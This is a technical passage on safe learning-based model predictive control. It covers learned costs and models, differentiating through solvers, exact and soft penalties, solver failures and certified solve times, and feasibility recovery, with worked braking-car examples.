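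The first term is smallest when a₀ is the best action in the real world. Each later term is zero if the plan continues with the best action for the predicted state, and positive otherwise. The plan with the smallest total therefore starts with the best real-world action, even if its predicted states never occur.

Gros and Zanon illustrate the result with one state variable. The real system is s′ = s + a, the cost of a step is s² + 2a², and there is no discounting. The best policy is a = −s/2, with a total cost of 2s². Suppose the planner uses the model s′ = 2s + a instead. With the original stage cost and an unlimited horizon, it would choose a = −1.57s, and the real total cost would be 8.8s². The theorem's stage cost is

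ℓ̂(s, a) = −5s² − 4sa + 2a².

With a one-step horizon and the terminal cost 2s², the planner minimises ℓ̂(s, a) + 2(2s + a)² = 3s² + 4sa + 4a². The minimum is at a = −s/2, which is the correct action. Longer horizons give the same action.

The terminal cost is essential in this example. Under a = −s/2, the wrong model predicts that the state grows by half at each step. A planner with an unlimited horizon and no terminal cost, whose plan must bring the state to zero, would choose a = −4s/3, at a real cost of 5.1s². Gros and Zanon show that a planner with an unlimited horizon can omit the terminal cost only if γⁿV(sₙ) goes to zero along the predicted states.

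For a finite horizon, the theorem needs a weaker condition. Under the best policy, the model must predict only states in which V is finite. With a hard constraint, V is infinite wherever a violation is unavoidable, so the condition can fail near the edge of the safe set. Suppose the braking car is 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s and can decelerate at 5 m/s², but the model uses 4.5 m/s². Full braking would stop the real car in time, but the model predicts a next state from which the car could not stop before the wall. The modified cost of the only safe action is then infinite, and the planner has no usable plan.

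The larger obstacle is that the modified cost contains Q and V, and anyone who knew Q could pick the best action without a planner. Gros and Zanon also acknowledge that in most practical problems no value of θ reproduces the modified cost exactly. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the cost, terminal cost and constraints are worth tuning even when the model stays wrong. In practice, the algorithm learns approximate versions of them from data.

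### Differentiating through the solver

To adjust θ, the algorithm must compute how the planner's action changes with θ. The planner's solver searches for the best plan, which satisfies a set of equations called the optimality conditions. The algorithm can differentiate these equations without retracing the search.

Take a one-step problem with the model x′ = x + a and the cost ½a² + ½θ(x + a)², where θ is the weight of the terminal cost. At the best action, the slope of the cost is zero:

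a + θ(x + a) = 0.

For x = 1 and θ = 1, the solution is a = −0.5. If θ changes slightly, a must change so that the equation still holds. Differentiating with respect to θ gives

(1 + θ)·da/dθ + (x + a) = 0,

so da/dθ = −0.25. Raising θ to 1.1 should therefore move the action to about −0.525, and the exact answer is −0.524. If experience shows that a slightly stronger push would reduce the real cost, the algorithm raises θ.

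If we add the limit a ≥ −1 and start from x = 3, the planner chooses −1 instead of the −1.5 it would choose without the limit. A small change in θ leaves the action at −1, so the derivative is zero and the algorithm learns nothing about θ from the action in this state. It could still learn about the limit, because if learning may move the limit to a ≥ −1 + m, the action changes one for one with m.

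At x = 2, the unconstrained solution is exactly at the limit of −1. Raising θ doesn't change the action, but lowering it moves the action away from the limit, so the derivative differs between the two directions. Zanon and Gros (2019) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* that the chance of sampling a state at such a point is zero.

A full planning problem works the same way with more equations. Let y contain the planned states and actions and the multipliers of the active limits, and write the optimality conditions as r(y, θ) = 0. Then

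(∂r/∂y)·(dy/dθ) = −∂r/∂θ.

The derivative comes from solving a linear system whose matrix many solvers have already factorised while finding the plan, so computing it adds little work. The method requires that the active limits not duplicate one another and that the solution be a strict local minimum.

Gros and Zanon mainly use Q-learning, which compares two estimates after each step. One is the planner's optimal cost when its first action is fixed to the one the agent took. The other is the cost the agent incurred plus γ times the planner's optimal cost from the next state. The algorithm changes θ to reduce the gap. This trains the planner to predict costs, but Gros and Zanon warn that accurate predictions do not guarantee a good policy. Policy gradient methods improve the actions directly, using the derivative da/dθ, but neither approach is sure to find the best θ.

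### Why learning softens the limits

Infinite costs would make these updates meaningless, so Gros and Zanon soften the limits on the state by replacing h_θ ≤ 0 with h_θ ≤ σ, where the slack σ is never negative, and adding a penalty wσ to the cost. If w is large enough, the planner returns a plan with σ = 0 whenever one exists. If none exists, it returns a plan that violates the limits instead of returning no action.

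They tested the method in a simulation with two state variables. The first variable had to stay above zero, but the task rewarded keeping it near zero. Random disturbances, which the planner's model left out, pushed it downwards. At first the agent often broke the limit and received large penalties. In response, the algorithm added a bias to the model and changed the cost so that the agent avoided violations. When the researchers kept the model fixed, the algorithm mostly tightened the limits instead, and the agent performed less well.

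In a second simulation, of an industrial evaporator, learning kept the product further above its minimum concentration than an existing tuning method did, which lowered the operating cost by about 7%. Learning depended heavily on the starting point, and from a naive initial guess it had not converged after 100,000 samples.

The first simulation also shows a drawback of tuning everything for performance. The learned model did not converge to the real dynamics, because the algorithm optimized the actions rather than the accuracy of the predictions. An engineer who inspects the controller's plan may therefore see states that the agent will never visit, and constraining those predicted states may not keep the real ones within the limits. Much of the earlier section's case for MPC depended on being able to trust the predictions.

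### Learning within robust MPC

Zanon and Gros address this by restricting how learning can change the controller, which is a form of tube MPC with a linear model, tightened limits and an invariant terminal set. The controller assumes that every prediction error lies in a set W. Learning can reshape W, but the new set must contain every error observed so far. For example, if a car's brakes have fallen short of the model by up to 0.3 m/s², learning cannot lower the assumed maximum shortfall to 0.2 m/s², however much that would improve performance.

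Each cycle has four steps.

1. The solver finds a plan under the tightened limits, and the agent takes its first action.
2. The controller measures the prediction error and stores it if it lies outside the convex hull of the earlier errors, the smallest convex set that contains them.
3. The learning algorithm looks for a better θ, subject to the condition that W contains all stored errors.
4. The controller recomputes the tightening and the terminal set, and adopts the new θ only if the planning problem still has a solution.

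The last check is necessary because the proof of recursive feasibility does not cover a change to the problem. The proof applies again once the new problem has a solution.

The solver also chooses the exploratory actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds a random change to the action, which could push the agent over a limit. Zanon and Gros instead add randomness to the objective, for example by rewarding plans whose first action is close to a randomly chosen one. The solver still enforces every constraint, so the exploratory action is as safe as any other. However, the explored actions no longer vary evenly around the policy's own choice, which can bias policy gradient estimates.

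Learning can help even though the smallest W that fits the data is the convex hull. In one of the simulations the hull had 28 sides, and the tightening would have taken a lot of computation, so the planner used a four-sided set. A four-sided set has to be too large somewhere, and learning determines where. When the task moved the target to the upper position limit, the algorithm fitted W more closely on the side that mattered for that target, and the agent could operate slightly nearer to the limit.

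Zanon and Gros prove that the probability of ever breaking a limit is at most 1 − η, where η is the probability, given the data, that W covers every error that can occur. They also show that η cannot reach 1 without further assumptions about the system, because a finite number of observations cannot rule out a larger error. If an error falls outside W, the controller enlarges W at once, but the planning problem may by then have no solution. Softening the limits keeps the controller running in that case, but the system may be unsafe for a time.

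For an agent with hard constraints, the most defensible approach is probably to tune the costs freely but apply stricter rules to changes in the model and limits that protect the agent. Zanon and Gros suggest a similar split for future work, with one fixed model for safety and other, adjustable models for predicting cost.

### Where the network sits

Other designs combine a neural network with the solver and train the two together. Whether the agent's action still stays within a limit depends largely on whether the network runs before or after the solver.

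| Design | What learning controls | What produces the final action | Do the solver's limits bind that action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC with learned parameters | costs, feedback gain and error set | the solver | yes, while errors stay within the set |
| Actor-critic MPC | the planner's cost | the solver | yes, if they are constraints and not just costs |
| Safety-embedded decision process | a subgoal for the planner | a separate path follower | no, they bind only the planned path |
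| Residual MPC | a correction to the planner's output | the sum of the two | no |

### Learning the cost and the terminal value

A planner with a short horizon needs a cost that reflects what happens after the horizon, and the terminal cost F is the natural place for it. Without a terminal cost, the braking car's one-second plans left out the cost of stopping later, so from 15 m the car first braked at 2.6 m/s² and then had to brake harder. If F were the true cost of the rest of the stop, the same planner would brake at about 4.4 m/s² immediately and then ease off. A network can learn such a function from experience, as one does for the reward estimate in Banerjee and colleagues' shield.

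As long as the plan must still end in the terminal set, a mistake in F affects performance but not recursive feasibility, because the shifted-plan proof doesn't use F. If the designer drops the terminal set and relies on a learned F to keep the agent out of danger, an error in F can lead to a crash.

*Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control* (Romero, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2023) uses learning to shape the planner's cost function. Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, together with a critic that estimates the total reward to come. Here the actor contains a differentiable MPC, which plans the next few moments, while learning adapts its cost function to goals beyond that horizon. This suits drone racing, where the aim is a fast lap and it is hard to write by hand a cost function for half a second of flight. Romero and colleagues flew the controller on different tracks in simulation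 and on a real drone. They also found a relationship between the critic's estimates and the planner's cost function.

The network runs before the solver, so it can change which feasible plan is best but can't make an infeasible plan acceptable. Any limit the solver enforces as a constraint therefore applies to the action it returns, provided nothing such as exploration noise is added afterwards. A limit that appears only in the learned cost isn't guaranteed to hold, because the network can lower the weight on it.

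### Choosing a subgoal for the planner

Another design leaves the planner's constraints unchanged and uses the network to choose where the planner should aim. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a robot has to push a box to a goal without touching obstacles. The network picks a subgoal, and a trajectory optimiser finds a smooth path that ends as near to it as possible while keeping a set distance from every obstacle. A third component steers the robot along the path. The network learns with soft actor-critic to choose subgoals that get the box to the goal, with no penalty for collisions. If it picks a point inside an obstacle, the optimiser ends the path short of the obstacle.

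The researchers compared this design with five safe learning methods on six tasks from Safety Gym, the predecessor of Safety Gymnasium, with the cost limit set to zero. CPO had the highest success rate of the five on every task, and none of the other four succeeded on more than 11% of runs on any task.

| Task | Success, with optimiser | Unsafe steps per run, with optimiser | Success, CPO | Unsafe steps per run, CPO |
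|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, level 1 | 55% | 0 | 11% | 28.0 |
| Point, level 1 | 84% | 0 | 77% | 5.0 |
| Car, level 1 | 88% | 0 | 83% | 14.4 |
| Ant, level 1 | 79% | 0.48 | 2% | 9.4 |
| Point, level 2 | 57% | 0 | 40% | 27.4 |
| Car, level 2 | 58% | 0.25 | 38% | 41.6 |

To test whether the optimiser itself prevented unsafe steps, Yang, Zhou and colleagues replaced it with a policy trained by a Lagrangian method to reach subgoals safely. On the first three tasks, the number of unsafe steps rose from zero to 40, 24 and 7 per run. The reward fell on two of these tasks but more than tripled on the first, where the robot could take shortcuts through the obstacles. This is good evidence that the explicit constraint prevented the unsafe steps, although the comparison covers only static obstacles whose positions the robot could sense.

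The constraint still applies to the path, not the robot's motion. The optimiser doesn't model the robot's dynamics and assumes that it can follow any sufficiently smooth path. For most of the robots, the path follower is itself a learned policy, trained without obstacles, and it can drift off the path or overshoot a turn. The plan keeps a wider distance from obstacles to allow for some of this error, but the error has no proven bound. Violations also occurred during training, because the researchers fixed the optimiser's constraint penalties to save computation and encourage exploration. They adjusted the penalties properly only when testing the finished policy.

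### Correcting the planner's output

*Residual MPC* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts a network after the planner. Both run 100 times a second on a 25 kg humanoid robot. The planner computes joint torques, and the network adds a correction, scaled down to a tenth, to the leg torques. At the start of training, the robot therefore walks almost as planned, and the network only has to learn to correct the planner's errors.

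Jeon and colleagues compared three controllers in simulation: the planner alone, the planner with the correction, and a network trained end to end without a planner. They trained the correction network and the end-to-end network with the same rewards and under the same conditions.

The correction extended the range of speeds that the robot could follow by about 78% forwards, 12% sideways and 9% in turning, compared with the planner alone. The end-to-end network covered a similar range, but by vibrating the robot's ankles and gliding across the floor, while the corrected planner took proper steps. The gliding exploits the simulator's contact physics and would probably not work on a real robot. The corrected planner also needed less simulated experience than the end-to-end network and reached a higher reward, although 1,000 training iterations took three to four hours instead of about 30 minutes.

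The corrected planner also handled uneven ground and walking rhythms that were not in its training, while the robot soon fell with the planner alone. The correction pointed almost exactly opposite to the planner's torques around the time a foot landed or lifted off. Jeon and colleagues tested the controller on the real humanoid walking forwards, sideways and turning, but limited these tests to avoid damaging it.

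The safety results are mixed. The planner had no constraint against the robot's legs hitting each other, and its knees collided during fast turns. Training penalized such collisions, and the network learned to raise the body and swing the legs differently, which prevented them in the turning test. However, the penalty made avoiding collisions only a preference in the reward, rather than a hard constraint.

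The planner constrained the joint positions, the joint speeds and the friction at the feet, but only in its own plan. Nothing checked the torques after the correction, so these limits were no longer enforced on the robot's actual motion. Even a small correction can violate a constraint. If the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, a learned correction that reduces the solver's full braking from 5 to 4.8 m/s² makes it hit the wall at 2 m/s.

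A small scaling factor reduces this risk but does not remove it. To keep both the correction and the constraint, a designer can pass the corrected action through a safety filter, so that a solver again determines the final action.

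## What the solver adds to safety, and what happens when it fails

Solvers and learned policies differ in how they treat a limit, and a problem with one variable is enough to show how. Suppose an agent wants its action u to be close to 5 but may not go above 3:

minimise (u − 5)² subject to u ≤ 3.

The answer is u = 3. At that point the cost falls at a rate of 4 as u rises, so relaxing the limit slightly would lower the cost by four times the relaxation. This rate of 4 is the limit's multiplier.

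The limit can instead be replaced with a penalty for exceeding it. A linear penalty adds w·(u − 3) to the objective being minimized when u is above 3. If w is 4 or more, the penalty is at least as large as the gain from exceeding the limit, so the agent stays at 3. If w is 2, it goes to 4. A quadratic penalty adds w·(u − 3)², which is almost zero for a tiny excess, so the agent always exceeds the limit a little. The last column of the table shows what happens if the agent's target changes from 5 to 8.

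| How the limit enters the problem | u with target 5 | u with target 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | 3 | 3 |
| Linear penalty, weight 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Linear penalty, weight 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Linear penalty, weight 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 9 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Quadratic penalty, weight 99 | 3.02 | 3.05 |

A linear penalty can therefore replace a constraint exactly, but only if its weight is at least as large as the multiplier. With the new target, the multiplier is 10, so a weight of 4 is no longer enough. No finite weight makes the quadratic penalty exact.

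The same thing happens to the braking car when its state changes. In the MPC example, the car was 15 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the multiplier of the terminal condition v²/10 ≤ d was about 21. A penalty weight of 25 per metre of missing stopping distance would have produced the same plan. At 10 m from the wall, where only full braking is safe, the weight must be at least 95 to produce the safe plan. With a weight of 25, the car brakes at 3.1 m/s² instead of 5 m/s².

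A penalty in a reward function usually has one weight for all states, so that weight would have to exceed the largest multiplier the agent will meet. Nobody knows that number in advance, and a very large weight can stop the agent from learning the task, as it did with the four-legged robot of Achiam and colleagues. The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training but still uses a single weight for the whole task. A solver in effect computes a new multiplier for every limit in every state. It can also report that no plan meets the limits, whereas an ordinary policy network returns an action even then.

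### The optimality conditions

If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the planning problem is a quadratic program (QP). With all the planned actions collected in a vector x, it reads

minimise ½·xᵀHx + fᵀx subject to Ax ≤ b.

Suppose the cost is convex, so that it curves upwards or stays flat in every direction. A plan x is then optimal exactly when there is a multiplier λᵢ for each limit i such that

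- Hx + f + Aᵀλ = 0,
- Ax ≤ b,
- λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i,
- λᵢ·(Ax − b)ᵢ = 0 for every i.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. The first means that any further reduction in cost would have to push against a limit. The last allows a positive multiplier only for a limit that the plan touches.

In the opening example, the first condition is 2u − 10 + λ = 0. If λ is zero, u is 5, which breaks the limit. If u is 3, λ is 4 and every condition holds. A real planning problem is harder because it may have hundreds of limits, and the solver has to find which of them the best plan reaches.

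### How solvers search

An active-set method starts with a guess at the answer to that question. It treats the limits in its guess as equations, ignores the others and solves the resulting linear system. If the solution breaks an ignored limit, the method adds that limit to the guess. If a multiplier is negative, it drops the corresponding limit. In the example, it starts with no limits, finds u = 5, adds the limit and finds u = 3 with λ = 4. Such methods usually need few rounds, but in the worst case the number of rounds grows exponentially with the problem's size.

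An interior-point method avoids guessing by replacing the condition λ·(3 − u) = 0 with λ·(3 − u) = μ and gradually shrinking μ towards zero. With μ = 1 the solution is u = 2.78, and with μ = 0.1 it is 2.98. The solver approaches the limit from inside, and at each step it solves a linear system involving all the limits at once.

Sequential quadratic programming (SQP) handles nonlinear models by solving a series of QPs. It replaces the model and the limits with linear approximations around the current guess, solves the resulting QP, moves to its solution and repeats. Suppose the car is d = 8 m from the wall and we want the highest speed v that satisfies v²/10 ≤ d, which is 8.944 m/s. From a guess of 10 m/s, the first round gives 9 m/s, and the second gives a speed that is too high by less than a millimetre per second. Both answers break the true limit, and how far the final answer exceeds it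 depends on when the solver stops.

Most controllers warm-start the solver, using the previous plan shifted by one step as the starting point. The real-time iteration scheme also solves only one QP per control step. Because the state changes little between steps, the plan improves while the agent is moving. But each plan satisfies only a linear approximation of the limits, which a sudden disturbance can make inaccurate.

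### Planners that sample

Some planners use neither derivatives nor multipliers. The cross-entropy method draws many action sequences from a bell curve, simulates them, keeps the few with the lowest cost, fits a new bell curve to those and repeats. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) takes a weighted average of the sampled sequences, with weights that increase exponentially as cost falls. Both methods need only a simulator, so they work with contacts, collisions and neural network models that are difficult for derivative-based solvers.

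They can enforce limits on the actions by cutting off values that are too large. For limits on the state, they have to either add a penalty, which brings back the problem of choosing a weight, or reject every sequence that breaks a limit. Even then, averaging the remaining sequences can produce an unsafe one. If one safe plan passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, their average may run straight into it.

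Rejection works well when most plans are safe, but random sampling is least reliable when few are. Suppose a sampler picks each of the car's ten braking values at random between 0 and 5 m/s². From 15 m at 10 m/s, about three quarters of the plans meet the terminal condition. From 10.5 m at the same speed, fewer than one in 100 million do, although the filter's solver found one. A cross-entropy planner with a well-chosen penalty could overcome this by moving towards full braking over several rounds, or a designer could add full braking to the samples.

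*Accelerating genetic optimization of nonlinear model predictive control by learning optimal search* (2023) adds a fallback for this. Its planner evolves a population of candidate plans and excludes every infeasible one. If none is left, or if the computation has used a fixed share of the control cycle, the planner keeps the previous plan, shifted by one step. The guarantee then depends on the previous plan and the terminal set, and the sampling only improves performance.

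### How a solver can fail

The most basic failure is that the problem has no solution. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) attributes this to disturbances and to errors in the model and the estimated state, and notes that the controller then has no action to apply unless an auxiliary controller takes over.

Handing over to another controller requires the solver to detect that the problem is infeasible, which common solvers sometimes fail to do. In *EIQP*, Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025) generated random QPs and added contradictory limits to each. MATLAB's standard solver, quadprog, missed many of the contradictions, and its detection rate fell as the problems became numerically harder. The popular solver OSQP also missed some, even when allowed 500,000 iterations. The paper's own solver, EIQP, detected all of them.

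With a nonlinear problem, the solver may also fail to find a feasible plan when one exists. Suppose a car must pass an obstacle in the middle of the road with a sideways offset y of at least 1 m in either direction, so that y² ≥ 1, and the road extends 3 m to each side. If SQP starts from y = 0, its linear approximation of y² ≥ 1 is 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. From y = 0.1, the approximation requires y ≥ 5.05, which is off the road. From y = 0.5, it requires only y ≥ 1.25, and the solver finds a feasible plan. A failed nonlinear solve therefore doesn't prove that the agent is in danger. Designers can try several starting points, or start from a plan known to be feasible.

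A nonlinear solver can also stop at a poor local solution, for example a detour round the wrong side of an obstacle. The optimality conditions hold there too, because they depend only on how a plan compares with nearby plans. The agent then performs worse, but it stays safe as long as the plan is feasible.

The last way the solver can fail is by running out of time. Nearly all QP solvers cap the number of iterations to guarantee that they stop. Wu, Xiao and Braatz call this cheating, because the solver may stop before its answer is good enough. They add that a controller often needs more iterations just after a sudden disturbance or during a sharp turn, so a fixed cap is most likely to stop the solver too early in the situations where its answer matters most.

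Wikner, Arnström and Axehill (2026), in *On Real-Time Feasibility of High-Rate MPC*, ran their controller on a real drone's onboard processor 500 times a second, which left 2 milliseconds for each plan. When they lowered the penalty on motor commands from 900 to 50 to make the drone follow its path more closely, the solver missed its deadline during a diagonal descent, which made the drone drop below its target height.

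### A feasible plan is enough

The proof of recursive feasibility requires each plan to meet the limits and end in the terminal set, but the plan need not be optimal. In the suboptimal MPC of Rawlings and colleagues, the solver starts from the shifted plan and can return it unchanged if it finds no improvement.

Once the agent is inside the terminal set, their algorithm also evaluates the plan that the backup controller would follow and starts from it if it scores better on the objective. As a side effect, the action depends on the previous plan as well as the state, so the agent may act differently when it returns to the same state. Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright prove in *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC* that such controllers also remain stable under small disturbances and measurement errors. With hard limits on the state, the result needs an additional continuity assumption.

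However, the solver's last plan before the deadline may not be feasible. In the opening example, the active-set method would have returned the infeasible u = 5 if it had stopped after one round. A controller should therefore simulate the returned plan, check it against the limits and use the shifted plan if the check fails.

Another approach is to reserve a margin for the solver's error. *Suboptimal MPC with a Computation Governor* (2024) stops the optimiser after a limited number of iterations and tightens the constraints to cover the remaining error. *Iterative State- and Control-Dependent Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a similar argument for nonlinear models. Each of its iterations reduces the distance to the final answer by at least a fixed factor, so a designer can bound how far an early answer may violate the constraints and tighten them accordingly. The margin makes the agent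 more cautious, and fewer iterations require a larger margin.

### Guaranteed solving times

A deadline is safe only if the designer knows the longest time the solver can take. Designers can bound this time for convex QPs, and recent work has made the bounds much more usable.

EIQP is an interior-point method that always takes the same number of iterations for a problem of a given size. It first scales the problem so that the initial error is at most n + 1, where n is the number of limits. Each iteration then multiplies the error by exactly 1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1). To reach an error of ε, the solver needs

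log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))

iterations, rounded up. With 100 limits and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is 438. Two extra variables in the problem show at the end whether it was feasible, so the solver can also hand over to a backup controller on time. The count doesn't depend on the numbers in the problem, which matters for real-time iteration because the linear approximation, and with it the QP, changes at every step.

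EIQP is slower than the interior-point methods in most software. Wu, Xiao and Braatz note that those methods usually need fewer than 50 iterations, although they have no proof of convergence and can diverge on some problems. They tested EIQP on a desktop computer with an Apple M4 chip, using a standard model of a fighter aircraft whose controller had to act every 50 milliseconds.

| Horizon in steps | Solving time | Average violation of the limits |
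|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 ms | 0 |
| 10 | 8.7 ms | 0 |
| 15 | 22.8 ms | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 47.6 ms | 0.0009 |
| 25 | 86.3 ms | 0.0103 |

With a horizon of 20 steps, the solver met the deadline but allowed small constraint violations. Longer horizons make the QP numerically harder, so the same error tolerance allows more violation. A tighter tolerance would remove the violations, but solving would take longer. The researchers recommended ten steps, so in practice accuracy limited the horizon before computation time did.

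In *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (2025), Wu, Che and colleagues acknowledge that earlier certified solvers were usually slower than the best uncertified ones. Their new algorithm is five times as fast as its predecessor and has a guaranteed maximum number of iterations, though it stops earlier when it can. It handles only upper and lower bounds on each variable, which covers limits on the actions but not hard limits on the state. *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n³) Time Complexity* (2025) reduces computation by replacing the full linear system in each iteration with a series of small updates.

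Active-set methods need a different kind of certificate because the number of rounds they take depends on the problem. For a fixed linear model, only the measured state changes from one QP to the next, and the possible states fall into a finite number of regions. The solver makes the same sequence of guesses for every state in a region. Wikner and colleagues computed these regions for their drone, timed the solver on one state from each and recorded the longest time. When they timed it on the same number of random states instead, about 1.2 million, they missed the worst case.

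The result also depends on which states the designer includes. The solver was too slow for some states in a large box around those from a test flight, though the drone would probably never reach many of them. In a tighter region fitted to the flight data with some margin, the longest solving time was 1.375 milliseconds, within the 2 available. The timing guarantee doesn't apply if a gust pushes the drone out of that region. The researchers also relaxed some formal assumptions about the processor, and their controller limited the motor commands but had no terminal set or limits on the state. The experiment is therefore good evidence about solving times, but it doesn't test the safety guarantee of MPC.

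General nonlinear problems have no comparable bound on the time to find a feasible plan. Real-time iteration makes computing time predictable by solving only one QP, but the bound applies to that QP, not to the original problem.

### Softening the limits

Designers often let a plan exceed the state limits by a penalised slack σ so that the solver always returns an action. Gros and Zanon did this to keep their learning algorithm running. Limits on the actions can stay hard, since the agent can always satisfy them.

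The standard reference on exact penalties is Kerrigan and Maciejowski's *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (2000). With an exact penalty, the soft-constrained controller behaves just like the hard-constrained one whenever a feasible plan exists. *BP-MPC* (2023) combines a linear and a quadratic penalty, which is exact only if the linear part has a large enough weight. *A probabilistic validation approach for penalty function design in Stochastic Model Predictive* (2020) uses a linear penalty because its disturbances may be unbounded, and no controller can then guarantee that a hard-constrained problem stays solvable. *Embedded nonlinear model predictive control for obstacle avoidance using PANOC* (2019) notes that quadratic penalties are common. The opening example suggests that a designer who uses quadratic penalties should draw obstacles slightly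 larger than they are.

When the car is 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, no feasible plan exists. If the terminal condition is soft and its linear penalty has a weight of 100, the solver brakes fully, which is the best possible response. With a weight of 25, it brakes at only 3.1 m/s² and the car hits the wall harder than necessary. Very large weights can also cause problems. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear term may be harmful, and *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* notes that a large quadratic penalty can weaken the stability properties of soft-constrained controllers.

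Softening the constraints removes the guarantee, because a plan may break a limit by any amount if the cost is low enough. The solver also no longer reports when the original problem is infeasible. A monitoring program can recover that information by raising an alarm whenever any slack is positive.

### Keeping the previous plan

If the solver fails and the old plan was feasible, the agent can take the next action from that plan and run the solver again at the following step. The predictive safety filter's shrinking horizon is a version of this.

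This remedy keeps the hard limits and needs almost no computation, but it gives up feedback. The old plan starts from a predicted state, so if a gust has pushed the agent somewhere else, the remaining actions may no longer be safe. In tube MPC, the correction rule continues to act on such errors, so the old plan stays valid as long as the disturbances are within their bound. A new obstacle can still invalidate it. If the first problem has no solution, there is no earlier plan to keep.

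### Steering back to the feasible set

A controller with soft limits always has an action to apply, but nothing ensures that this action will bring the agent back within the limits. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, trace the problem to the shifted plan. If the best plan breaks a limit five steps from now, then one step later the shifted plan contains the same violation four steps ahead, and the total slack is unchanged. The solver may then find another plan with the same total, so the proof does not show that the total ever falls.

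Their recovery method first computes

g(s) = min { α·σₙ + Σₖ ‖σₖ‖ }, with k running from 0 to n − 1,

over all plans that follow the model, use allowed actions and satisfy

- h(sₖ) ≤ −Δₖ + σₖ,
- g_T(sₙ) ≤ σₙ.

The margin Δₖ starts at zero and grows with every step of the plan. In one of the paper's examples, it grows by 0.005 per step. A predicted state that exceeds a limit by 0.1 needs a slack of 0.125 when it is five steps ahead, and 0.12 one step later, when it is four steps ahead. The shifted plan therefore needs less slack than the old one, so the total slack has to fall.

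The function g_T is a control barrier function that handles plans ending outside the terminal set. Its value is at most zero inside the set, and in a region around the set, some allowed action can reduce it. Adding such an action to the shifted plan makes it end closer to the terminal set than the old plan did. The weight α must be large enough that this progress outweighs any new violation along the plan.

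In operation, the algorithm repeats three steps.

1. It computes g for the current state and records the slacks. This can run in parallel with the policy, because it doesn't depend on the proposed action.
2. It solves the filter's problem with each limit relaxed by exactly the recorded slack, and looks for the first action closest to the policy's proposal.
3. The agent takes that action.

If the current state needs no slack, the algorithm behaves like an ordinary predictive safety filter with slightly tighter limits. Otherwise, g falls at each step. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, if no further disturbances occur, the agent converges to the set where g is zero, from which the original filter can keep it safe. The proof covers every starting state where g is below a certain value, a region at least as large as the one where g_T alone would work.

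The method was tested in two simulations. In an unstable linear system with two state variables, every run that started on the edge of the recovery region returned to the safe set. In the second simulation, a model car with a target speed of 5 m/s had to stay within 2 m of the centre line and within 45 degrees of its direction. All the sample runs from the most extreme starting states recovered.

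The method's growing margin excludes part of the safe set, and the method solves two optimisation problems per step instead of one. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest training a neural network to approximate g, which would reduce the computation but add approximation errors. The theorem also assumes that the solver finds the minimum, which is hard to ensure for a nonlinear model.

More fundamentally, the agent may keep breaking the limit while it recovers, and the theorem doesn't limit how long recovery takes. That is acceptable for a car that has drifted half a metre out of its lane or a reactor that is slightly too warm. The guarantee doesn't help the car that is 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, which needs 10 m to stop. No action can stop it in time, so it is outside the recovery region, and the controller had to act before it got there.

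## Which approach is cheaper to compute

A solver must compute a new plan in every control cycle, while a trained network repeats the same short calculation, so the network nearly always needs less computation at run time. Defenders of online solving reply that this ignores the computation needed to cover every state in advance, and that solving for one state is tractable but solving for all states is not.

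### One state or all of them

A drone's state has 12 variables, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. If a designer divides each variable's range into 100 points and uses dynamic programming to compute an action for every combination, the table of actions has 100¹² = 10²⁴ entries. At one byte each, they would fill a trillion one-terabyte disks. With ten points per variable, the table would fit on one disk, but it would resolve the drone's position only to about a metre in a room 10 m wide.

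A solver that works through the plan step by step does an amount of arithmetic in each iteration that is roughly proportional to

N·(n³ + m³),

where N is the number of steps in the plan, n the number of state variables and m the number of actions. For the drone, with four motors and a 50-step plan, this comes to about 90,000. Doubling the horizon doubles it, and doubling n and m multiplies it by eight. A grid with twice as many variables would have 10⁴⁸ cells.

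These figures overstate the solver's advantage, because the two methods don't compute the same thing. The grid gives the best action in every state and shows which states are safe. The solver gives a single plan, which may be only locally optimal if the model is nonlinear. Computing the full set of safe actions in a state is as hard as dynamic programming, according to the lecture slides *MPC & RL* (Gros and Zanon, 2021). MPC avoids that computation because it needs only one safe action and its plans can end in a terminal set much smaller than the largest safe set. This helps greatly with complex robots. *Safe Large-Scale Robust Nonlinear MPC in Milliseconds via Reachability-Constrained System Level Synthesis* (Fang and Chou, 2026) puts the practical limit of nonlinear reachability methods at about ten state variables, while its own planner handles a humanoid with 75.

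The 10²⁴ cells are a good reason not to use an exact table. But a neural network doesn't store a grid, so the number of cells doesn't show that a learned policy must take a lot of computation.

### Integer choices and contacts

The claim about a single state holds most reliably for convex quadratic programs, whose solving time designers can bound in advance. It also mostly holds for smooth nonlinear problems, such as flying between obstacles. Each iteration takes little computation, but the solver may need many iterations or fail to find a feasible plan that exists (see the previous section).

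Solving a trajectory problem at every step can take much longer when the plan contains either-or choices. A heater that must be fully on or fully off at each of 50 steps has 2⁵⁰ possible plans, or about 10¹⁵. Most solvers improve a plan through small changes, which isn't possible when the only options are on and off. Branch-and-bound methods can rule out large groups of plans at once and often finish quickly, but their worst-case time still grows exponentially with the number of choices.

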